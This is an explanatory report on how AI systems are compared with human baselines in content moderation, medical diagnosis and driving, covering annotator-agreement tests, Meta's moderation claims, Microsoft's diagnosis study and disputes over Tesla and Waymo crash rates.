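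This test requires the same annotators to label every example, but a platform's reviewers each see different posts, and a record may not show who labelled what. The AltRA-Test, which Omar and colleagues published in November 2026, needs only several labels per post, from any reviewers. It draws a random sample of posts and picks three human labels for each to form a panel. It then copies every panel, replaces one human label in each copy with the AI's, and compares the alpha of the two sets. The test repeats this several hundred times. The AI passes if, in at least 95% of the repetitions, the alpha of the panels that include it falls short of the all-human panels' alpha by less than the margin.

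For panels of three, the margin is

0.1 × (1 − the human panels' alpha)

so it allows disagreement to rise by a tenth. If the human alpha is 0.53, as for hate speech, the margin is 0.047, and panels that include the AI must score above about 0.48. If it is 0.90, the margin is only 0.01.

Calderon and colleagues advise a smaller margin when annotators are unreliable, whereas the AltRA-Test gives a larger one when they disagree. This newer rule suits posts on which sensible people differ, but like any margin that grows with disagreement, it also makes the test easier to pass when annotators disagree because they were poorly trained. In simulations, a model that labelled at random never passed when agreement among the human annotators (alpha) was above 0.1, but it passed in 62% to 92% of runs when alpha was below 0.05. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when alpha is at least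 0.2.

Otherwise the test did well. In simulations with 200 examples, 98% of models that were better than the human annotators passed, as did fewer than 5% of those that were worse. Omar and colleagues also tried 45 combinations of model and prompt on a real dataset of simple photographs that came with correct answers. Eight of the nine combinations that were at least as accurate as the average person passed, and none of the other 36 did.

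### How newer models compare with people

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets, though not every model on every dataset. With a standard prompt, the models passed in 71 of 201 cases, and in 95 if each model could use its best prompt. The second figure slightly overstates the models' performance, because each had several attempts. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one prompt.

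Four of the datasets involve judgments that moderators also make. The table gives alpha for panels of three people and for panels in which a model replaced one of them.

| Task | Three people | With Gemini 3.1 Pro | With GPT-5.6 Terra | With Llama 3.2 (3B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abuse aimed at chatbots | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| Who is in the wrong in a personal story | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.08 |
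| Irony | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Unsafe chatbot replies | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.14 |

The two larger models agreed with the human annotators about as well as another person would on the first three tasks, but the small one did not. None of the models passed on a fifth dataset, of hate speech. That dataset is the closest of the five to a moderator's work, but its labels came from 7,912 annotators who each saw a handful of comments. A model that doesn't agree well with them might still agree with trained moderators, who work from a detailed rulebook.

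The dataset of unsafe chatbot replies also shows that an AI can match annotators overall but not a particular group of them. All 123 annotators labelled every conversation, and their age, education, gender and race are known. Four models passed when the panels were drawn from all annotators. When Omar and colleagues ran the test separately in 13 groups, only Gemma 3 12B passed in all of them. The other three narrowly failed among Latino annotators. Requiring a model to pass in every group applies the no-worse rule to viewpoints instead of patients, and it can likewise fail a good model by chance.

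All five datasets are in English, so they can't show whether models do as well as moderators in Amharic or Burmese. Staff at Meta have complained most about the models' performance in those languages.

### What platforms measure

Platforms publish three main figures. Prevalence is the share of views that go to rule-breaking posts. Precision is the share of removals that were correct. The overturn rate is the share of appeals that succeed. There is a trade-off between prevalence and precision, because a platform that removes less makes fewer wrong removals but leaves more harmful posts up. In early 2025, after cutting back its automated removals, Meta reported about half as many mistakes in the United States. Over the same period, bullying and harassment on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.07–0.08%.

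The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation, and the largest platforms must break these down by official EU language. These figures would be the best available evidence on how accuracy varies by language, but the Act doesn't say how to calculate an error rate. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, 120 of them wrongly. It receives 40 appeals, 12 of them against wrong removals, and restores only those 12 posts. The platform wrongly removed 12% of the posts, but it could report an error rate of 1.2% by dividing restored posts by removals, or 30% by dividing them by appeals.

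| Ways to state the error rate | Result |
|---|---|
| Wrong removals found by checking all 1,000 | 12% |
| Posts restored after appeal, as a share of removals | 1.2% |
| Successful appeals, as a share of appeals | 30% |

All three figures describe the same system. The middle one can also fall because appealing becomes harder and fewer people do it, which makes the error rate appear to improve. None of the three includes harmful posts that the platform left up.

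Even precision depends on reviewers' labels. Meta estimated in January 2025 that one or two of every ten removals might have been mistakes. For the third quarter of that year, it reported precision above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram. If the reviewers checking those removals disagree as often as reviewers usually do, some of the apparent errors reflect disagreement about the rules, which no AI could eliminate.

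### What Meta and TikTok said

In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that over the next few years it would use more advanced AI to find and remove severe violations, such as scams, more accurately. Its bar was still to outperform current enforcement. By June, Meta said that AI did half of its content review, according to Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026). That headline applies the 90% to staff, but The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, describes it as a share of the review workload for certain kinds of content, which Meta wanted to reach by the end of the year. A Chinese summary of the same reporting, 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), adds that the change could save billions of dollars a year and that people usually handle appeals.

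In November, after employees complained to the *Guardian*, Meta said its latest tests showed that its new AI systems make 13% fewer mistakes than humans, on average, and find 10% more violations (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). At those rates, if human reviewers remove 880 posts correctly and 120 wrongly, the AI would remove 968 correctly and about 104 wrongly, raising precision from 88% to about 90%.

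Taken at face value, Meta's result is enough for someone who asks only for parity, and for some who want a clear lead. But Meta's statement doesn't include the number of posts, a confidence interval, the source of the right answers or a description of the humans. It also gives only an average, so the system could do worse than humans in some languages. If a fifth of human mistakes were in smaller languages, a system that made 35% more mistakes in those languages and 25% fewer elsewhere would still make 13% fewer overall.

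The employees described this pattern to the *Guardian*, saying that the AI has trouble with nuance, particularly outside English, that it removes posts it shouldn't, and that users find it harder to get mistakes fixed. *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) quotes the newspaper's report that some review teams had lost half or two-thirds of their staff. These accounts come from a few insiders during layoffs and can't show how often the AI is wrong. Both they and Meta's average could be true, and Meta could settle the question by publishing its test results for each language.

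Meta's choice of training data makes the comparison with human moderators harder to interpret. RedUSERS's *Meta quiere moderar el 90% del contenido de sus redes con IA* (2026) reports that the company has switched from Google's Gemini to its own model, which it trained on human moderators' decisions. Such a model will tend to repeat mistakes that moderators share, and a test against moderators' labels will count those mistakes as correct. As Meta employs fewer moderators, it gets fewer new human labels for testing the next model.

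When TikTok put hundreds of British moderation jobs at risk in August 2025, it said that automation already removed more than 85% of the content it took down for breaking its rules. This figure shows software's share of the removals but not how well it moderates, since a program that removed every post on the site would bring the figure close to 100%.

### Whether accuracy is the right test

Some critics think accuracy is the wrong thing to compare. A removal is a decision about what someone may say in public, so they think the person is owed a reason, a chance to object and a human who can change the outcome. One Meta employee told the *Guardian* that human reviewers are "kind of essential for making these nuanced decisions and policy decisions".

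European law partly allows for such disagreement. Under the Digital Services Act, a platform must tell users why it removed a post and whether it used automation. Users have at least six months to complain, and the platform may not decide complaints by automated means alone. Users can also take the dispute to an independent body. Dobler (2026), in *Meta-Beschäftigte werfen der KI-Moderation falsche Löschungen vor*, covers these rights for German businesses alongside Meta employees' complaints of wrongful deletions by AI moderation.

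The opposing view is that a platform makes too many decisions for individual hearings to matter much. The legal scholar Evelyn Douek has argued that regulators should judge the whole system's performance instead of correcting it post by post. The earlier example supports her, since appeals fixed only 12 of 120 wrong removals. Replacing the reviewers with an AI that made 104 wrong removals would leave fewer posts wrongly removed, even if nobody could appeal. But if appeals had restored 40 of the 120 posts, only 80 would have stayed down, and the AI would need an appeals process that restored at least 24 of its 104 to do as well. A fair comparison therefore has to count appeals on both sides, and Meta's figures don't appear to include them.

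The decision process may affect people's sense of legitimacy less than either side assumes. In 2022 Christina Pan and colleagues showed American Facebook users moderation decisions and randomly varied who had supposedly made them: contractors, algorithms, expert panels or juries of users. Participants considered expert panels more legitimate than algorithms or juries, but whether they agreed with the decision mattered more than who had made it.

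Human moderation also harms many moderators, who spend their days looking at the worst material on the internet. Heer quotes the journalist Charles Arthur's remark that critics object both when people do this work and when AI does it. Heer replies that Meta chose to build platforms too big to moderate well. That may be fair, but it doesn't settle which method Meta should use now.

The strongest argument against relying on accuracy concerns borderline posts. If 60% of reviewers would remove a certain kind of post, and 1,000 such posts each go to one reviewer, about 600 come down. An AI that predicts the majority view removes all 1,000. It agrees with a randomly chosen reviewer 60% of the time, while two reviewers agree with each other only 52% of the time, so it looks better than a person on any test that rewards agreement. But it has removed a whole category of speech that 40% of trained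 reviewers would have allowed. Omar and colleagues offer a stricter version of their test, which also fails an AI that makes the panel agree much more than people do.

There is also a case for consistency. With human reviewers, whether such a post stays up depends on who sees it, which is hard to defend to whoever the decision goes against. But if the platform wants one answer for everyone, it should openly rewrite the rule and then test the AI against the new rule. Otherwise a 60–40 split among contractors determines the answer without anyone having to defend it.

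## How baselines are tilted, and what prevents it

Suppose a company tests its AI on 400 scans that all show a disease. The AI can also read each patient's records, and it finds 340 cases, or 85%. The hospital will accept the AI if it is non-inferior to human readers with a margin of five percentage points. Doctors read the same 400 scans under four arrangements.

| Comparator | Cases found | Found only by the comparator | Found only by the AI | AI's result, with 95% interval | Verdict |
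|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor on duty | 336 | 24 | 28 | 1 point better (2.5 worse to 4.5 better) | Passes |
| The best doctor | 364 | 40 | 16 | 6 points worse (9.6 to 2.4 worse) | Fails |
| Two doctors, with an alarm from either one enough | 376 | 48 | 12 | 9 points worse (12.7 to 5.3 worse) | Fails |
| The doctor on duty, without the records | 300 | 20 | 60 | 10 points better (5.7 to 14.3 better) | Passes, even if the hospital requires a five-point lead |

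The width of each interval depends on the scans where the two sides disagreed. The AI leads the doctor on duty by (28 − 24) ÷ 400, or one percentage point, with a standard error of √(28 + 24 − 4² ÷ 400) ÷ 400, or 1.8 percentage points.

Any of the first three comparators could be fair, depending on who would otherwise read the scans. The two-doctor panel would also raise more false alarms, which the table leaves out. The last comparator is fair only if the hospital's doctors work without records. A company that wants its software to pass, or a department that wants it to fail, can often get the result it wants by choosing the comparator, without falsifying data.

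### A comparator with a handicap

Microsoft tested a diagnostic system called MAI-DxO against doctors. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into exercises. The doctor or AI starts with a few sentences about a patient, asks questions, orders tests and commits to one diagnosis. A language model with the full case file supplies the answers.

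MAI-DxO got about 80% of the cases right, using tests that cost about $2,400 per case. Twenty-one American and British doctors, with a median of 12 years' experience, tried the 56 most recent cases. They got 19.9% right, at $2,963 per case, and the best doctor got 41%.

The researchers barred the doctors from using search engines, language models and other online sources, because the cases are on the internet and a search could have turned up the answer, but doctors normally look things up. All 21 were generalists, who would often have referred such patients to a specialist. They also worked alone, while the software simulated a panel of five doctors with different roles, including one who challenged the leading diagnosis. The researchers asked the doctors to complete as many cases as possible, and the doctors spent about 12 minutes on each.

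The gap is so large that these handicaps probably don't explain all of it. GPT-4o, a 2024 model working without the simulated panel, got 49.3% right, better than the best doctor. The study is good evidence that such software beats a generalist working alone without references on very hard cases, but it doesn't show that the software beats a hospital. Nori and colleagues ask whether to compare the software with one physician or a whole team. Researchers could test it against teams of doctors by giving them an offline medical library and cases that no journal has published yet.

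### Unlike conditions

Tesla's Autopilot steers, brakes and accelerates while a human driver supervises. From 2018, Tesla published Autopilot's crash rate each quarter, next to the rate for Teslas that people drove themselves with safety features such as automatic emergency braking. *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* (Goodall, 2023) found that Autopilot's rate was 43% lower on average between mid-2018 and early 2021.

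But drivers used Autopilot mainly on freeways, where crashes are rarer. About 93% of its miles were on roads with speed limits of at least 55 miles per hour, compared with 30% of the miles people drove themselves. In a large study of ordinary American drivers, crashes were 2.01 times as frequent per mile off freeways as on them. Goodall used that ratio to estimate how Autopilot would have done on a normal mix of roads. For the first quarter of 2021, the calculation goes like this:

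1. Autopilot had 23.9 crashes per 100 million miles. If f is its freeway rate, then 0.93f + 0.07 × 2.01f = 23.9, so f is 22.3 and the rate on other roads is 44.9.
2. Ordinary drivers do 28% of their miles on freeways. With that mix, Autopilot's rate would be 0.28 × 22.3 + 0.72 × 44.9, or 38.6.
3. The same adjustment raises the rate for manual driving from 48.8 to 49.5.

Autopilot's lead in that quarter falls from 51% to 22%. Over all 11 quarters, the average lead falls from 43% to 10%, and in two quarters Autopilot did worse than manual driving. These figures are rough, because the split between road types came from only 25 Teslas, mostly driven around Boston.

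Comparing Autopilot with all American driving introduces more differences. Tesla's *The Bigger Picture on Autopilot Safety* describes Autopilot as about ten times safer than the US average and five times safer than a Tesla without the technology switched on. If both figures are right, Teslas without it switched on were already twice as safe as the average car. One reason is the age of Tesla owners. Many are between 50 and 70, and drivers that age have fewer crashes than young drivers. Goodall estimated that adjusting for age would raise the reported crash rates by 11%.

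Tesla has since changed its method. Its November 2025 report on Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a newer system that also drives on city streets, separates highways from other roads but still compares the system with the average American vehicle, which is more than 12 years old. Koopman shows in *New Tesla FSD safety data* how much this baseline matters. On highways, the average vehicle travels 1.5 million miles per major collision, manually driven Teslas with modern safety features about 5 million, and Teslas using the system 8.9 million. By this measure, the system is 5.9 times as safe as the average vehicle but only 1.8 times as safe as the manually driven Teslas.

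Tesla agrees that comparing its own cars with each other is the most direct method, and treats the national average as supporting evidence. Even the factor of 1.8 may be too high, because drivers may choose to use the system on easier trips. In June 2026, US senators asked Tesla to prove its claim that the system is ten times safer than people, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Says FSD Is 10 Times Safer Than Humans, Senators Want Proof* (2026).

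### Choices made after seeing the results

A non-inferiority test limits false approvals to 2.5% only if the designers fix the margin before they see the data. In the opening example, the confidence interval comparing the AI with the best doctor extended to 9.6 points worse for the AI. A company that then announced a ten-point margin would pass. If it always set the margin just beyond the end of the interval, it would pass every time, however bad the AI was. MASAI's designers registered their 20% margin before enrolment, which matters because the trial would have failed with a 15% margin.

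Picking the best of several attempts is a milder version of the same problem, because some of the extra passes are luck. Omar and colleagues did this when they used each language model's best prompt.

A company can also redefine the baseline. In January 2023, Tesla revised the crash rates it had published for 2018 to 2021. *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* reports that the revision lowered Autopilot's rate by only 3.6% on average, but raised the rate for driving without Autopilot to about the level Tesla had previously reported for cars with no active safety features. Because about 93% of drivers keep front crash prevention switched on, the new baseline is probably too high, which makes Autopilot look better than it is. It is unclear from the figures whether Tesla did this deliberately or sorted the data incorrectly.

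### Outcomes and test cases that favour the AI

Tesla's own data count a collision as major if it sets off an airbag or a similar restraint, while the national figure it uses for comparison counts crashes in which a vehicle was towed. Koopman notes that some towed cars have no airbag deployment, so the national figure includes crashes that wouldn't count if a Tesla had them. If 40% of the crashes in the national figure were of this kind, the system's lead over the average vehicle would shrink from 5.9 times to 3.5. Tesla chose the towing data because it considered them the closest match among the government's records.

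Tesla attributes a crash to its driver-assistance system only if the system was active within five seconds before impact, while federal reporting rules use 30 seconds. If a driver takes over six seconds before impact, Tesla counts the crash as manual driving. This lowers the system's crash rate and raises the manual-driving rate it is compared with.

Errors in the mileage can be just as misleading. Hackaday (2019) describes a US government finding that the rate of crashes severe enough to set off airbags fell by 40% after Tesla added Autosteer. Quality Control Systems, a small research firm, sued to get the data and found that for many cars the government had counted missing mileage from before Autosteer as zero, which made the earlier crash rate look too high. Only 5,714 of about 43,800 cars had complete records, and their crash rate had risen by 59%. That increase isn't a reliable estimate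 of Autosteer's effect either, because those 13% of cars may have been unusual.

The choice of cases can also tilt the baseline. Every patient in Microsoft's test had a disease, usually a remarkable one, so the researchers couldn't measure false alarms. Suppose 10 of 1,000 ordinary patients have a rare disease. An AI finds eight of them and wrongly suspects the disease in 5% of the others, while a doctor finds two and wrongly suspects it in 1%. If the test included only the 10 sick patients, the AI would score 80% and the doctor 20%, but those scores wouldn't count the roughly 40 extra people without the disease whom the AI sent for unnecessary follow-up.

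A shift toward harder cases can also make an AI look worse. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a critical newsletter, reports that the share of the system's miles driven off highways rose from 36% to 42% within a year, and that crashes grew faster than miles. Tesla's baseline has about three times as many major collisions per mile off highways as on them. At those rates, the shift alone would raise the system's overall crash rate by about 7%, even if it drove as well as before on each type of road.

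### Comparators that are too strong

People who would lose work to an AI can tilt a comparison the other way. A department that picks the doctors for a trial might send its best one, which in the opening example changes the AI's result from a pass to a failure.

A comparison can also be too hard on the AI even when no one has a motive to tilt it. In July 2026, researchers at Hunter College and the advocacy group Open Plans compared Waymo's cars with New York's taxi and ride-hail drivers, and concluded that Waymo's rate of crashes causing death or serious injury was 1.5 times the drivers' rate. Gothamist reports that the team considered these professionals a fairer benchmark than typical drivers, and 14 times safer. That choice is reasonable, since a robotaxi replaces a taxi. But Waymo objected to applying its record from one place to another, and it had no commercial service in New York to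 compare.

The crash counts were also very small. Miller (2026), in *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?*, writes that a single crash in San Francisco makes up a third of the statistical case. A person driving a Tesla at 98 miles per hour hit a line of cars at a red light, and one of those cars bumped an empty Waymo. If the case is based on three crashes, the uncertainty due to chance is so large that Waymo's true rate could be anywhere from about a third of the human drivers' rate to more than four times it. Without the San Francisco crash, the two rates would be about equal. But leaving it out only for Waymo would be unfair, because records of human drivers also include crashes they didn't cause.

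The same report found that Waymo had about 67% fewer crashes causing any injury than the city's professional drivers. This is much stronger evidence because such crashes are more common. City Journal also argues that Waymo easily beats professional drivers on comparable statistics.

### The dispute over Cummings's crash rates

Missy Cummings, a professor at George Mason University and former safety adviser to the US road safety regulator, has compared driverless cars in California with human drivers. Land Line's *Self-driving vehicles not ready for prime time, study suggests* (2025) gives these rates, in crashes per 100 million miles:

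| Drivers | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Average human drivers, off interstates | 224 |
| Waymo | about 1,000 |
| Uber and Lyft drivers | nearly 1,400 |
| Cruise | 3,000 |
| Zoox | 4,000 |

Cummings concluded that Waymo was at best as safe as ride-hail drivers, whom she considered four to six times as dangerous as the average driver. The New York team took the opposite view, that professional drivers are 14 times safer. They probably disagree mostly because the New York figure covers only serious injuries, while the Cummings figure includes minor crashes.

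In its own analysis, by contrast, Waymo (2023) reported 210 police-reported crashes per 100 million miles for its cars, 57% fewer than the 485 for human drivers in the same areas.

The main objection to Cummings's comparison is that its two sides count different crashes. Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *RAVE checklist*, explain that companies must report any driverless-car crash that causes damage, however slight, while people report fewer than half of their crashes to the police. They also note that counting crashed vehicles instead of crashes makes the human rate 1.8 times as high. The 224 figure appears to count crashes, because the national rate is about 185 police-reported crashes per 100 million miles on all roads.

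These corrections account for most of the disagreement. The insurance institute's researchers judged that only about 22% of the driverless-car crashes they reviewed were serious enough that a person would have reported them to the police.

| What is counted | Waymo | People | Waymo compared with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cummings's figures | 1,000 | 224 | 4.5 times as many |
| Only the 22% of Waymo's crashes that people would report | 220 | 224 | About equal |
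| The same, counting vehicles for people too | 220 | 403 | 45% fewer |
| Waymo's figures | 210 | 485 | 57% fewer |

The corrected Waymo rate is close to the one the company reported. Most of the remaining disagreement comes from the human benchmarks, one national and one local. Cummings's claim that Waymo is more dangerous than the average driver therefore doesn't hold up, though the 22% covers several companies and Waymo's own share may differ.

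Cummings considered the crash rates too uncertain to be scientifically valid and didn't rely on them. She was mainly concerned with what caused the crashes. Nearly half were rear-end collisions, about twice the human share, and she attributes many of them to "phantom braking", when a car stops for something that isn't there. The mechanism is plausible and worth investigating, but the share of rear-end collisions is weak evidence for it. Suppose people have 100 crashes, 25 of them rear-end collisions. A car that was hit from behind just as often but had two-thirds fewer crashes of other kinds would have 50 crashes, half of them rear-end collisions.

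Cummings's ranking of the companies is better supported, because all three report under the same rules. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* also found that Waymo crashed less often than Uber drivers in San Francisco and that Cruise crashed more often, but the samples were too small to show whether driverless cars were safer or more dangerous than human drivers.

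### How common weak comparisons are

In 2020 Myura Nagendran and colleagues published a review in the *BMJ* of studies that compared deep learning with clinicians on medical images. Of the 81 studies that were not randomised trials, only nine collected data prospectively and six took place in a real clinic. The median number of experts in the comparison group was four, and the reviewers rated 58 studies at high risk of bias. Even so, 61 abstracts described the AI as at least comparable to clinicians.

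A 2025 review by Hirotaka Takita and colleagues pooled 83 studies of generative AI in diagnosis and rated 76% of them at high risk of bias. The AI was about as accurate as non-specialist doctors but 15.8 percentage points less accurate than experts. The models were from mid-2024 or earlier, so the gap is out of date, but the result shows that the comparison depends heavily on which doctors a study recruits.

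Outside medicine, *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 tests of AI models that interpret images. Only 49 reported how people performed. Of those, one stated a time limit for the participants and one gave their screen resolution. The participants may still have had reasonable conditions, but readers can't check.

### What each safeguard can catch

Registering the comparator, outcome and margin in advance prevents researchers from choosing them to fit the results, but they can still register a weak comparator. Registration is also less useful for crash studies, because crash reports are often public before anyone writes a plan. A company could avoid this problem by registering an analysis of miles its cars haven't driven yet.

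Reporting rules make a bad design easier to see. Under the 2012 extension of the CONSORT guidelines, researchers reporting a non-inferiority trial should state the margin, justify it and show the confidence interval against it. They should also explain whether the comparator is similar to the one that earlier trials showed to be effective. A reader can then spot an unusually weak comparator or a claim of equivalence based on "no significant difference", but still has to judge whether the margin is too generous.

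The RAVE checklist covers crash studies of driverless cars. Its 15 recommendations include matching the two sides on crash definitions, roads and units, measuring uncertainty, and not assuming that fewer minor crashes mean fewer deaths. These would have caught the main problem with Cummings's comparison and most of the problems with Tesla's. The checklist also recommends reporting crashes per mile, because miles per crash can mislead. Going from one million to two million miles per crash halves the crash rate, while going from five million to six million cuts it by only 17%.

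When researchers can't remove a bias, the checklist advises them to test how much it matters or to make assumptions that understate the car's safety. Such assumptions protect the public from an unsafe car, but a regulator who took the cautious figure as the best estimate might delay a safe one. Seven of the checklist's 15 authors worked for companies developing driverless vehicles, though others came from universities and the insurance industry. The checklist is voluntary. It is meant for cars without human drivers, so Tesla's supervised system falls largely outside its scope.

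Kevin Wei and colleagues published recommendations in 2025 for comparing general AI models with people. The recommendations cover how to choose and recruit participants, whether people and models get the same tasks and resources, and how to report results. Wei and colleagues used their checklist to review 115 existing studies and found widespread shortcomings. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a reporting standard for tests of whether AI could help with chemical or biological weapons. It similarly requires developers to state how many people took part, their qualifications and what resources they could use, or to explain why there was no human comparison.

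Microsoft's study would do well on most of these points, since Nori and colleagues disclosed the ban on search engines and the lack of specialists. A checklist helps readers notice a disclosed handicap, but it doesn't stop anyone from writing a headline that AI is four times as accurate as doctors.

Independent data can reveal mistakes that a company or regulator has missed, as it did in the Autosteer case. But data can be only partly independent. Cruise used a human crash rate that University of Michigan researchers had calculated with support from Cruise and its owner, General Motors. The researchers studied ride-hail drivers in a busy city, which was a sensible comparison, but a company that pays for a benchmark can decide whether and how to use it.

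Mandatory mileage reporting would fix a more basic problem: outsiders can't calculate crash rates for Waymo's competitors. IIHS counted 70 crashes involving those companies that were probably serious enough for people to report to the police, but had no mileage to divide them by. If companies had to report miles by road type and city, outsiders could also make Goodall's kind of adjustment without having to rely on 25 cars. The human crash rate would still be uncertain because many drivers don't report their crashes, according to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026). Better surveys of ordinary drivers would therefore help as much as better reports from the companies.
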